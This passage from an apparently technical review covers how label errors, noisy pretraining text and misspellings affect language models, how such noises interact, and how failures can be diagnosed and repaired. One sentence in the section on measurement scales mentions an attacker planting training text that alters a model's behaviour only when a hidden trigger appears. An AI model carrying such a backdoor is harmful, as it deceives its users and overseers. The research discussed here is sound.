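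A model can also face something equivalent to label noise when every demonstration is labelled correctly. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, prove that if the true rule is a curve, linear attention learns only its straight-line part, and the rest adds to the error as noise would. The theorem of Shi and colleagues treats features that a small model hasn't learned in much the same way. For that model, part of these features' effect on the score acts like small random errors in the labels.

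### A theory with the opposite conclusion

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, also analyse linear attention on regression tasks, but they conclude that larger models are more robust. Their measure of size is m, the length of the query and key lists, which is also what limits the rank in the theory of Shi and colleagues. Their noise is a shift of size ρ in the distribution of rules between training and testing, chosen to do as much harm as possible. For d features and N demonstrations, they bound the worst-case error by

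ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a small remainder

The second term shrinks as m grows, so the shift that a model can tolerate grows in proportion to √m.

The two theories differ partly because one is about a shift in the rule and the other is about random errors in the labels. The bound is also weaker than it looks. Its proof assumes that the trained model performs ridge regression, a standard method for fitting such rules to noisy data. The formula for ridge regression doesn't contain m, so the factor √(d/m) comes from an added assumption about how a model's sensitivity falls as its heads grow. That assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Ridge regression also needs a new matrix for every prompt, but the single layer that Shi and colleagues analyse uses the same v₁, v₂ and so on for all prompts.

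Zhang, Zhang and Liu tested 21 real models with 0.1 to 7 billion weights by flipping some of the labels in their prompts. They measured robustness as the largest share of flipped labels at which a model stayed above 70% accuracy. With eight examples in the prompt, this share rose from 0.44 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights to 0.51 with 1.5 billion and 0.59 with 3 billion. The last two figures are hard to interpret because they exceed one half, the largest share of labels the researchers describe flipping.

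The measure also favours models that are more accurate to begin with. A model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 72% passes, but one that falls from 71% to 69% fails. Across the 21 models, the correlation between accuracy with correct labels and this measure was 0.90. Large models can therefore be "safer" by this measure but "less robust" in the tests of Shi and colleagues, who looked at how far accuracy fell.

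### Following the prompt or following the word

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), a study of real models, suggests an explanation that doesn't need weak features. It traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights learn made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar". Much as in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, later heads copied the labels of sentences in the same category as the new one. This resembles linear attention, which also weighs each label by how similar its demonstration is to the new case.

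When labels are meaningful, both the demonstrations and the usual meaning of the words influence the answer. The copying heads account for the first influence, while the second comes from elsewhere in the model. Gao and Gao also found "brake" heads, which normally work against the most recent label. In one family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, these heads suppressed the usual meaning of the words more strongly in the models that leaned further towards flipped labels. A large model could therefore reverse its answers because the balance between the two influences has changed, even if it has learned no irrelevant features.

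Factors other than size also affect this balance. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested models with other designs, some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights. All of them learned flipped labels from the prompt on tasks that depend on understanding a given text, such as detecting hate speech.

Studies of distracting text also conflict on whether larger models are more robust. In *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), larger models could be less robust when reference material contained text that resembled an instruction, and step-by-step reasoning made many models more distractible. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on several kinds of distractors, and the larger models generally lost less performance. Most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 billion weights, and the results for 14 and 32 billion were nearly identical.

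Differences in the kind of distraction may explain the disagreement. Text that resembles an instruction gives a model something to follow, as flipped labels do, and larger models are often better at following the prompt. When the distracting text is merely irrelevant, the same ability may help them find the part that matters. The theory of Shi and colleagues predicts that the larger model will do worse in this case too, because it has used its extra capacity to learn irrelevant features.

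## What happens when two kinds of noise are measured together?

Testing the theory of Shi and colleagues requires varying the noise in both training data and prompts. This takes a lot of compute with large language models, because every change to the pretraining text requires training a new model. Small models that learn artificial tasks take little compute to train, and in one experiment with such models, noise in training made them more robust to noise in their prompts.

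### Practising on inaccurate scores

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained small versions of GPT-2 on regression prompts like those in the theory, with 20 equally strong features per example. They added random errors with a standard deviation (σ) of up to 1 to the scores in the training prompts, then tested every model on prompts with errors ranging from none to σ = 1.

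Models with 12 and 6 layers did about equally well on clean prompts whatever their training. Once σ in the test prompts exceeded about 0.5, the 12-layer models that had trained with noise did clearly better than those that had trained with little or none. Smaller models benefited less, and training with large errors made a 3-layer model noticeably worse on clean prompts.

All these errors are small compared with the correct scores, which have a standard deviation of about 4.5 (the square root of 20). Even at σ = 1, the typical error is less than a quarter of a typical score. The experiment therefore tests the effect of slight inaccuracy, and we can't infer much from it about flipped labels.

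A model that trains on inaccurate scores learns to trust each score a little less. Cheng and colleagues compare this with ridge regression, which for a single feature estimates the weight as

estimated weight = (sum of feature × score) / (s + λ)

Here s is the sum of the feature's squared values, so it grows with the number of demonstrations. A larger λ pulls the estimate towards zero. When the true weights have a variance of 1, as they do here, the best λ is the variance of the errors, σ². An ideal model that had only ever met exact scores would therefore use λ = 0, and one that had trained with σ = 1 would use λ = 1. The mean squared error of the estimate is

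error = (λ² + sσ²) / (s + λ)²

| Evidence in the prompt, s | σ in the test prompt | Error after exact training scores (λ = 0) | Error after noisy training scores (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0123 |

When the prompt contains little evidence, caution halves the error on a noisy prompt but causes an error on a clean one. When there is plenty of evidence, caution makes almost no difference. The two methods perform equally well at σ² = s / (2s + 1), which gives σ = 0.58 for s = 1 and never more than 0.71 for any s. A crossover near 0.5 roughly matches this calculation.

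The calculation probably exaggerates the benefit, because real models don't follow the formula exactly. With about 20 demonstrations, as many as there are features, the λ = 0 method makes very large errors on noisy prompts. But Cheng and colleagues' model, trained on exact scores, kept improving at that point, so it must already have behaved as if λ were somewhat above zero.

The large model in Shi and colleagues' theory trained on exact scores, so it never learned to discount the prompt errors that came in through its weak features. Adding errors to its training scores narrowed the gap with the small model, for the same reason noisy training helped here. Training noise can therefore help or harm depending on whether it resembles the noise in the prompt.

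Cheng and colleagues varied training noise and prompt noise together only for errors that follow a bell curve. In a separate test, they gave several other kinds of error to a model trained on exact scores. It tolerated bell-curve errors up to a σ of about 0.45, but only about half that for errors that multiplied the score and for occasional errors of a fixed size. With these two kinds, it did worse than a program that always answers zero. They didn't test whether training with one kind of error protects a model from another, and ordinary web text contains many kinds.

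### The same mistakes in training and in a prompt

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, put the same mistakes into worked solutions. They trained one model on these solutions and gave them to another as examples in its prompt. The tasks included adding numbers and finding the median of a list, with every intermediate step written out.

They distinguished static mistakes, which don't affect later steps, from dynamic mistakes, which do. Suppose a solution adds 58 and 67. It adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 5, 6 and 1 to get 12, so the answer is 125. With a static mistake, the carried 1 is misprinted as a 7 but the rest of the solution is unchanged, so the answer is still 125. With a dynamic mistake, the 7 is also used in the next sum, which becomes 18, so the answer is 185.

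For the training experiment, Havrilla and Iyer fine-tuned Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million weights, on 20,000 solutions. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a particular task. The model learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every solution were wrong, but it failed when 90% were wrong. When the training examples contained only answers and no steps, accuracy fell steadily to zero as the share of corrupted examples rose.

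Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the model tolerated static mistakes because it could check a step against several earlier ones. Digit frequencies may also explain part of the result. If a corrupted digit is equally likely to become any of the nine others, then with 70% corruption the right digit still appears 30% of the time, and each wrong one about 8% of the time. Over thousands of examples, the right digit is clearly the most common. With 90% corruption, all ten digits appear equally often, so the model can't learn from their frequencies which one is right.

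Dynamic mistakes did more damage. When each newly computed number had more than a 50% chance of being corrupted, the model failed at every task. Even a correct step after a dynamic mistake starts from the wrong number, so the later steps are no longer reliable evidence about the calculation.

In the prompting experiment, GPT-4 received six worked solutions. It added correctly 92% of the time when all six were clean, but its accuracy fell roughly linearly to zero as the share of solutions with static mistakes rose. When it had to find the median of five numbers, its accuracy fell from 37% to 20%, the same as guessing. Dynamic mistakes ruined its performance on both tasks even when few of the solutions contained them. Deleting steps was the only kind of noise that did less harm than expected, because GPT-4 can add well without seeing any steps.

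Static mistakes therefore did far more harm in a prompt than in training. One likely reason is that errors average out over 20,000 training examples but not over six examples in a prompt. The comparison is uneven, though, because the two experiments used very different models. Havrilla and Iyer also never gave a noisy prompt to a model trained on noisy solutions, so their results can't show whether the two kinds of noise interact.

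*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) has the same gap. It compares three flaws in fine-tuning data on three tasks, always using clean test questions. These are the accuracies for judging whether a review is positive or negative, with 40% of the training examples corrupted:

| Model | Clean training data (%) | Flipped labels (%) | Typing errors (%) | Grammatical errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
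| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |

Flipped labels did by far the most damage because they teach the model wrong answers. Typing and grammatical errors, which only make the question slightly harder to read, did almost no damage. The study cites a similar result from machine translation, where errors in the translations a model learned to produce did more harm than errors in the source text.

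Some of the figures are erratic. Llama 2's score for answering questions about a passage fell from 85.7 to 79.0 with 20% wrong answers and to 52.2 with 30%, but rose to 73.9 with 40%. The ranking of the three flaws is more reliable than the size of any one drop in score.

Models sometimes scored slightly higher when their training data contained typing errors, and the researchers suggest that the errors made the models more robust. Clean test questions can't show whether this is true, so the researchers would have to give misspelt questions to models trained with and without typing errors. This would also show whether typing errors in the training data interact with those in the questions.

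### Repeated text weakens copying

Pretraining data can also affect how strongly a model responds to its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which make a model more likely to predict B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. Halawi and colleagues named their label-copying heads after these.

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) examines models that trained on some passages many times. Crawlers often collect several copies of the same page, so repetition is a common flaw in pretraining text, even when every copy is accurate. Repeating 3% of the text could reduce a model's ability to copy from its context to that of a model a third of its size, while its next-token loss only rose to that of a model about 1.15 times smaller. The repetition also weakened the induction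 heads, which help models copy from context.

Repetition within a passage has the opposite effect. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, induction heads are more likely to form when pairs of words recur often and the second word reliably follows the first. When a name recurs throughout an article, the model can predict it better by looking back at earlier uses. When the whole article recurs during training, the model can presumably memorise it, so looking back helps less.

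If weaker induction heads also copy fewer labels, a model trained on repeated text might be less misled by wrong demonstrations and less helped by correct ones. Repetition and wrong labels together would then do less harm than the sum of their separate harms. This is a conjecture, because the experiments on repeated text didn't vary the noise in the prompt.

### Typing errors in second-language English

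Combining two flaws in one prompt is much easier because it doesn't require training a model. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured all four conditions needed to calculate an interaction. They used software to rewrite questions as beginners in English with eight different first languages might phrase them, with missing articles and verbs that don't agree with their subjects. They then added typing errors with the keyboard program MulTypo. A model has to handle both flaws at once when a learner types quickly, although second-language English is not noise in quite the same sense as a typing error.

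The next table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with typing errors at the highest rate, 0.7. The second-language figures are averages over the eight versions, and the interactions are calculated from unrounded averages.

| Model | Clean (%) | Second-language English (%) | Typing errors (%) | Both (%) | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 70.4 | 80.8 | 66.0 | +0.5 |
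| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 62.6 | +1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 69.2 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 50.9 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 69.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 42.2 | +12.8 |

For three of the models, the loss from both kinds of noise together is close to the sum of the separate losses. But Llama lost about 21 points from second-language English, 19 from typing errors and only 27 from both, well below the sum of about 40.

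Liu and colleagues also report strong subadditivity for GPT-5.2, but their average interaction of 10.8 points is probably a mistake. The interaction calculated from their own accuracies is 0.5 points at the highest rate of typing errors and almost exactly zero when averaged over all three rates. The same calculation reproduces the published averages for the other three models.

Llama's result depends heavily on its clean score. We can rewrite the interaction as

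interaction = clean − second-language only − typing errors only + both

If the clean score is 5 points too high, the interaction is also 5 points too high. Llama's clean score of 69.2% needs checking because it is identical to Qwen's and because Llama lost 10.5 points with one typing error per ten words, while the other models lost 2 points or less at that rate. The score may still be correct, since two models can easily tie.

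One way to avoid the problem is to leave out the clean score. Raising the rate of typing errors from 0.1 to 0.7 lowered Llama's score by 8.6 points in standard English and 5.4 points in second-language English. The combined effect is still smaller than the sum of the separate effects, but by about 3 points instead of 13.

Rewriting the questions in second-language English may also have removed information that some of them needed. GPT-5.2 lost 15 points on the rewritten general-knowledge questions, which is a lot for missing articles and simpler sentences. Liu and colleagues say that the rewriting preserves the meaning. But if it did remove needed information, typing errors could not make those questions harder to answer, and the two kinds of noise would look less harmful together than they are.

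On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the average interaction was only 0.1 points, but it may have differed between models. The sum of the separate losses ranged from about 24 points for the strongest models to 41 for the weakest, while the joint losses ranged only from 26 to 33. The joint loss may therefore have been slightly larger than the sum for the strongest models and smaller for the weakest.

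The direction of the interaction changed again when models had to write freely. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that Liu and colleagues scored with GPT-4o, the interaction was superadditive for GPT-5.2 (−0.21, from a clean score of 4.4) and DeepSeek (−0.15, from 4.1). It was +0.12 for Qwen and close to zero for Llama. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the interaction was subadditive for GPT-5.2 but still superadditive for DeepSeek.

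The paper has arithmetic problems here too. It gives an average interaction of −0.028 over all models on MT-Bench, but the four models' figures average −0.066. On IFEval it gives 0.010, but the models' figures average 0.031. These differences don't change the direction of either result, but the experiment is better evidence that the interaction varies with the task than it is for any one model's figure.

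### Two or three flaws in one request

Even two typing errors can have overlapping effects. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that two errors 15 or 25 tokens apart changed the direction of a Llama model's internal numbers 1.8 to 2.0 times as much as one error did, but only about 1.6 times as much when they were about 2 tokens apart. These changes inside the model don't necessarily change its answer.

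Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs*, combined flaws of different kinds. The task was to pick out and label the important parts of a request, such as the song and the singer in a request for music. They added typing errors, mistakes typical of speech recognition, and irrelevant text. ChatGPT, in its 2023 version, scored 59.7 out of 100 on clean requests. Its losses, calculated from the published scores, were:

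| Flaws | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech errors and typing errors | 42.4 | 32.1 | +10.3 |
| Speech errors and irrelevant text | 38.9 | 28.6 | +10.2 |
| Typing errors and irrelevant text | 31.6 | 33.3 | −1.7 |
| All three | 56.4 | 33.5 | +22.9 |

Speech errors overlapped strongly with the other two flaws, perhaps because speech errors and typing errors can both make a song's name unrecognisable. Typing errors and irrelevant text had a slightly larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, but this is weak evidence. When Dong and colleagues added complete worked examples to the prompt, the interaction between these two flaws became +4.3.

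The researchers also varied noise in both the demonstrations and the request. Replacing clean worked examples with noisy ones raised ChatGPT's score on misspelt requests from 58.7 to 65.0 and lowered its score on clean requests from 76.9 to 68.2. This resembles the result of Cheng and colleagues, in which practice with noise helped only when noise was present. But the changes were reversed when the demonstrations were single names with their labels. Noisy demonstrations then lowered the score on misspelt requests from 62.2 to 58.5 and raised it on clean ones from 74.1 to 78.4. Each score comes from only 30 requests, so chance could explain both patterns.

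### How floors and scales create or hide an interaction

In these experiments, combined flaws lower scores by less than the sum of their separate losses, but much of that difference may be a floor effect. ChatGPT could lose at most 59.7 points, and its separate losses from the three flaws add up to 56.4.

A similar effect occurs well above the floor, because a question that the model fails under both noises counts as only one loss. Suppose the model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and each of two noises alone makes it fail 20 of those 70. If the two sets of failures are independent, they share about 6 questions (20 × 20 / 70). The joint loss is then about 34 instead of 40, and the interaction is +6 even though neither noise changes the effect of the other. For Llama on MMLU, the same calculation gives an expected interaction of 5.7 points, almost half of the 12.8 in the table.

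The example assumes that noises act on the share of questions that a model still gets right. Other assumptions are equally possible, and each one gives a different prediction for GPT-5.2 on MMLU:

| What the two noises do if they don't interact | Expected accuracy with both (%) |
|---|---|
| Each subtracts a fixed number of points | 65.5 |
| Each multiplies the accuracy by a fixed factor | 66.4 |
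| Each multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed factor | 62.6 |
| Each multiplies the error rate by a fixed factor | 60.3 |

The actual accuracy was 66.0%. The two kinds of noise have practically no interaction when their effects are measured in percentage points, but they are clearly subadditive when measured in odds or error rates, because the model's accuracy was 3 to 6 points higher than those measures predicted.

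The choice of scale can also make noises look superadditive. Suppose a model gives odds of 9 to 1 that a film review is positive, and each of two noises divides those odds by 4. Either noise alone lowers the odds to 2.25 to 1, so the answer stays "positive" and accuracy doesn't change. Both together lower them to 0.56 to 1, and the answer becomes "negative". Accuracy therefore falls only when the noises are combined, even though each noise has the same effect on the odds as it does alone.

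The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit a clinic that wants to know how many patients will receive wrong advice, because they reflect the number of wrong answers. A researcher who wants to know whether one kind of noise changes how a model processes another has more reason to use odds, because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. Reporting the accuracy in all four conditions lets readers calculate the effect on either scale.

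If a kind of noise hurts performance in one condition and helps in another, the interaction remains on any scale that ranks better scores above worse ones. For example, training noise made the 3-layer model of Cheng and colleagues worse on clean prompts but better on very noisy ones. An attacker can create the extreme case of interaction by planting training text that changes a model's behaviour only when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt.

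None of these experiments varied pretraining noise, input noise and label noise together. An experiment that did would need eight conditions, but only the pretraining noise requires new models. Researchers could train one model on cleaner text and one on noisier text, then give each four kinds of prompt: clean, with typing errors, with wrong labels, and with both. They would need several models of each kind to rule out chance differences between training runs.

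## How can the source of a failure be found and repaired?

Unlike a researcher who adds noise on purpose, a user who gets a wrong verdict on a film review doesn't know whether the cause is a misspelling, a lopsided set of examples, a wrong label or the model itself. Repairing the prompt one piece at a time, and measuring the accuracy after each repair, can narrow down the cause.

### A substitution test

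Suppose the film-review prompt with 16 examples does badly on 500 reviews whose correct verdicts the user knows. The user runs the prompt as written, then with all the spelling corrected, then with eight favourable and eight unfavourable examples, then with the labels corrected, and finally with no examples at all. These are invented accuracies for four different causes:

| Version of the prompt | Misspelt reviews to judge (%) | Skewed examples (%) | Wrong labels (%) | Cause outside the prompt (%) |
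|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 78 | 80 | 55 | 74 |
| Spelling corrected | 90 | 80 | 56 | 74 |
| Examples rebalanced | 78 | 90 | 55 | 75 |
| Labels corrected | 79 | 80 | 91 | 74 |
| No examples | 76 | 87 | 87 | 72 |

In the first three columns, one correction restores the accuracy. The last row gives the accuracy without the examples, which shows whether the fault lies in them. Removing the examples removes the wrong labels, so accuracy rises from 55% to 87%. It doesn't help with the misspelt reviews, because those are the reviews the model has to judge. Removing the examples would have helped if the typing errors had been only in the examples.

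Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, use the same comparison to measure the harm done by examples or any other text in a prompt:

harm = error with the added text − error without it

A negative result means that the added text helped overall, but the text may still contain faults. In the *Semantic Anchors* experiments, the smallest Gemma model did far better with one wrongly labelled example review than with no examples. The user therefore needs to run the test with corrected labels as well as without examples.

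If the software always picks the most probable answer, running an identical prompt again adds no information. The repeats should vary things that ought not to matter, such as which reviews are used as examples and what order they appear in. In the *Order Matters* experiments, accuracy varied with the choice of examples by a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a gain of two points from one rebalanced prompt could easily be luck. An average over 20 prompts would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

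Changing one thing at a time can also give the wrong answer when a prompt has two faults. Here are two more invented prompts, each with typing errors and wrong labels:

| Version | Prompt A (%) | Prompt B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 66 | 70 |
| Spelling corrected | 68 | 88 |
| Labels corrected | 69 | 89 |
| Both corrected | 90 | 90 |

With prompt A, either fault is enough to spoil the answers. Correcting only one gains just two or three points, so the user might decide that neither fault matters, although correcting both gains 24. With prompt B, the faults do serious harm only together, and a user who stops after the first correction will blame whichever fault they corrected first. The user has to try every combination of corrections to catch such cases. Three possible corrections make eight versions of a prompt with examples. Removing the examples adds two more versions, one with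 the spelling corrected and one without.

The corrections also need to be kept separate. Correcting the labels can also change the majority verdict, so the user should count the labels before and after.

### When a clean prompt still fails

In the last column of the first table, nothing in the prompt makes much difference. Pretraining noise could be the cause, but the model may also be too small for the task, the instructions may not match what the user wants, or a later stage of training may have taught the model a bad habit. The list of "correct" verdicts may also contain mistakes. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can produce false statements even if it learned from error-free text.

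When a model's training data is public, users can search it for the source of a false statement. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training text of the institute's open OLMo models for passages that match a model's output word for word. If a model writes that goldfish have a three-second memory, and hundreds of training pages contain the same sentence, the model may well have learned the myth from them.

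Such a match doesn't prove that those pages caused the error, because the model might have written the same sentence without them. It could have learned the myth from pages that word it differently, which an exact search would miss. The search doesn't help with the film-review task, where the output is a single word, such as "negative", that appears on countless pages.

Retraining gives stronger evidence. If researchers train several models with the suspect text and several without it, and change nothing else, a consistent difference between the two groups must come from that text. Allen-Zhu and Li could attribute lost knowledge to junk biographies because they had trained comparable models without them.

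Training a finished model a little further takes less computation than retraining it from scratch, but it can also damage the model. In *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts*, Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025) trained Llama 3 8B further on web pages with artificial typing errors, and its accuracy at sorting clean news stories fell from 83.3% to 4.3%. The same amount of training on clean pages also lowered accuracy, to 68.9%, which shows that the typing errors did not cause the whole loss. The researchers suspect that training was unstable because they updated the weights after too few examples at a time.

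Outsiders can't search the training text of a closed model such as GPT-5.2 or retrain the model. They can show that a false answer persists with a clean prompt, recurs when they reword the question and matches a popular myth, but they can't prove which pages it came from, or even that it came from pretraining. The developer has the data, but retraining a large model to test one suspicion would usually cost too much. Experiments on smaller models are affordable, though their results may not apply to the large one. During training, a developer can also use the attention logits to tell whether noisy data or a high learning rate is the cause of a problem, but only if the run diverges.

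### Repairing the effects of noisy training text

The most direct repair is to filter out bad pages before training, and experiments with random garbage suggest how much a perfect filter could gain. Guo and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on web text in which they had replaced up to 15% of the sequences with random tokens. They then measured perplexity on a test that asks for the last word of a passage, where a lower figure is better:

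| Random sequences | Ordinary training | Extra clean text first | Synthetic warm-up first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 113.7 | 97.5 | 76.5 |
| 5% | 130.0 | 111.6 | 83.1 |
| 10% | 141.8 | 122.4 | 86.6 |
| 15% | 159.7 | 159.9 | 94.2 |

A filter that replaced all the garbage with real text would lower perplexity from 159.7 to 113.7, a drop of 29%. Longer training would probably reduce this benefit, because these models trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens and had little real text to spare. In practice, filters also discard some useful pages.

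The last column shows a different approach, which leaves the garbage in place and prepares the model for it. Guo and colleagues first trained each model for 1,000 steps on sequences generated by 1,000 small neural networks with random weights. Each network's next token depends partly on the tokens it has already produced. The sequences look like gibberish but contain long-range patterns that a language model can learn.

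With 15% garbage, the prepared model reached the ordinary model's final loss on 49% less web text. The warm-up therefore used 65 million synthetic tokens to save about 800 million tokens of web text. It lowered perplexity by 41% with 15% garbage and by 33% with none, so it also helped without noise, though less. The prepared model with 15% garbage did better than the ordinary model with none.

Warmed-up models learn to ignore noise during pretraining, not during the warm-up itself. In smaller models with 160 million weights, Guo and colleagues measured the attention from corrupted tokens to other corrupted tokens. It was higher in the warmed-up models at the start of pretraining, but within 2,000 steps it had fallen below the level in ordinary models, which increasingly used noise to predict more noise. The long patterns in the synthetic text seem to be essential, since a warm-up on completely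 random tokens had almost no effect, and neither did one on sequences that copied only how often single tokens, pairs or triples occurred in that text.

The warm-up also helped on naturally noisy web pages, and the gain was larger on the noisier half. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether it makes a model less likely to repeat false statements, and there is no obvious reason why it should, since a well-written myth has the same kind of structure as a well-written fact.

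Ru and colleagues propose a repair for people who can't retrain the model. It applies to small classifiers like theirs, which sort texts using a frozen model's internal numbers. They add a little random noise to those numbers and calculate the gradient, the direction in which training would move the classifier's weights, with and without the noise. The classifier then minimises

ordinary loss + λ × (size of the difference between the average gradients)

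where λ sets the importance of the second term. If the two gradients agree, small disturbances in the model's internal numbers have little influence on what the classifier learns. The hope is that it will also be less sensitive to disturbances left by pretraining noise.

With a linear classifier, the method raised the average accuracy of the model trained on Gaussian noise by 0.9 points. But it also raised the clean model's accuracy by 0.7 points, so the gap shrank by only 0.2 points. The model trained on 20% random noise gained about 0.2 points. The method also improved classifiers built on Llama 3 8B, from 75.5% to 77.1% across four other tasks. It seems to improve classifiers modestly in general but do little about pretraining noise in particular, and it can't change what a chatbot writes.

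### Repairing the effects of typing errors

A developer can make a model more tolerant of misspellings by training it on them, but ordinary next-token training would also teach it to write them. Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa avoid this by using two copies of the model. The original copy receives a clean page, while the copy in training receives the same page with typing errors. At each correctly spelt word, the second copy learns to match the probabilities that the original gives on the clean page. It isn't trained to predict the misspelt words. Half the pages stay clean so that the model can still process normal text.

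They then replaced words in the test questions with real misspellings from a published list, with a probability of one half. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Task | Clean, before (%) | Clean, after (%) | Misspelt, before (%) | Misspelt, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.6 | 94.6 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| News stories | 83.3 | 83.8 | 77.6 | 80.7 |

The training recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to misspellings on film reviews and about half on news stories, without reducing accuracy on clean text. It also helped with some kinds of damage that weren't in the training pages, such as a hyphen in the middle of a word. It did not always help the weakest model, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), which became worse at summarising misspelt documents.

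Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on noisy examples. The version with 7 billion weights improved on film reviews by 5% when 10% of the characters were wrong and by 19% when 30% were, and its accuracy on clean reviews didn't change. At the 30% rate, 83% of five-letter words contain an error, so the larger gain has little to do with ordinary typing.

Correcting a prompt's spelling before the model reads it needs no training. Tao and colleagues expect this to help search systems based on embedding models more than it helps language models, which tolerate wrong characters better. Automatic correction is also imperfect. When Kojima and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to correct real errors from the programming site GitHub, its version matched the human correction exactly in 82.9% of cases. The rest included errors it missed and words it shouldn't have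 changed.

Sometimes a small flaw damages only the form of the answer. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied stray spaces, such as an extra one after "Answer:". This kind of noise lowered the score of a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights from 43% to 0% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Random guessing would score well above zero, so the model had probably stopped giving its answers in the form that the scoring software required.

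One repair is constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens a model can use for its answer. The software subtracts a penalty from the probability of every token that isn't on a list of allowed answers, adds up the scores over several steps and picks the highest total. Suppose the next token has a 90% chance of being a space, which isn't on the list, and a 5% chance of being "positive", which is. With a penalty of 0.6, the space still scores higher, at 0.3 to 0.05. With a penalty of 1, no token off the list can score above zero, so "positive" scores higher. This may be why the Gemma model improved most sharply when the penalty reached 1.

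Constrained decoding, combined with an instruction that listed the allowed answers, brought the Gemma model back above 40%. A Llama model with 3 billion weights, which had fallen from 62.1% to 34.3%, recovered to 56.1%. The instruction alone wasn't enough. Constrained decoding can't help a model that has misunderstood a misspelt review, because a wrong answer such as "negative" is also on the list. It also requires someone to list every possible answer in advance, so it suits classifying film reviews and answering exam questions but not writing essays.

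### Repairing the effects of bad examples

Contextual calibration can help with skewed examples, but wrong labels call for a different repair.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained a version of GPT-2 to read ten demonstrations and write ten corrected labels, which replace the originals in the prompt for a larger model. To train the corrector, they took a tenth of the training data, which they knew was labelled correctly, and randomly changed 10% to 50% of its labels.

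The best result came from a task in which GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion weights, judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. With half the labels wrong, the corrector raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 76.2%, close to the 78.4% it achieved with clean labels. Accuracy reached only 72.1% when the corrector processed the demonstrations two at a time instead of together. Discarding suspicious demonstrations worked badly on this task because the classifier that chose them made too many mistakes.

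The corrector was less accurate on film reviews sorted into five grades. When 10% of the labels were wrong, only 67.3% of the corrector's labels were right, so it added more errors than it removed. It still raised GPT-Neo's accuracy from 31.8% to about 45% when half the labels were wrong. With clean labels, it lowered accuracy from 46.9% to about 45%, so it is not worth using on labels the user already trusts.

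The corrector needs examples with known labels for every new task. Early exit changes how the model processes the prompt instead. Halawi and colleagues limited the damage from wrong labels by stopping at the same layer for every question, whereas Wynn and colleagues let the stopping point vary:

1. After each layer in the second half of the model, the software converts the internal numbers into probabilities for the possible answers.
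2. If the most probable answer reaches a threshold, such as 80%, the model stops and gives that answer.
3. If no layer reaches the threshold, the software discards the demonstrations and uses the model's zero-shot answer.

Wynn and colleagues choose the threshold using a set of test questions with known answers. Each question scores +1 if the prompt's examples turn a right zero-shot answer into a wrong one, −1 if they turn a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers then use a statistical test to find thresholds that keep the average score below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.05, accuracy should fall no more than 5 percentage points below the zero-shot level.

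Earlier methods counted every negative value as 0, because the test accepts only values between 0 and 1. Wynn and colleagues instead add 1 to each value and to the limit, then divide by 2, so a limit of 0.05 becomes 0.525. This counts the benefit of helpful examples and lets the model stop sooner. On eight classification tasks with four Llama models, their method used 53% fewer layers on average than the older method at the same limit, and the average harm stayed within the limit for every model and task.

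But the average can hide harm to particular users. If good examples raise accuracy by 20 points for half the prompts and bad ones lower it by 20 points for the other half, the average harm is zero and the method passes the test. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no strong guarantee for the worst prompts. Their guarantee on average harm also assumes that future prompts resemble the ones used to choose the threshold.

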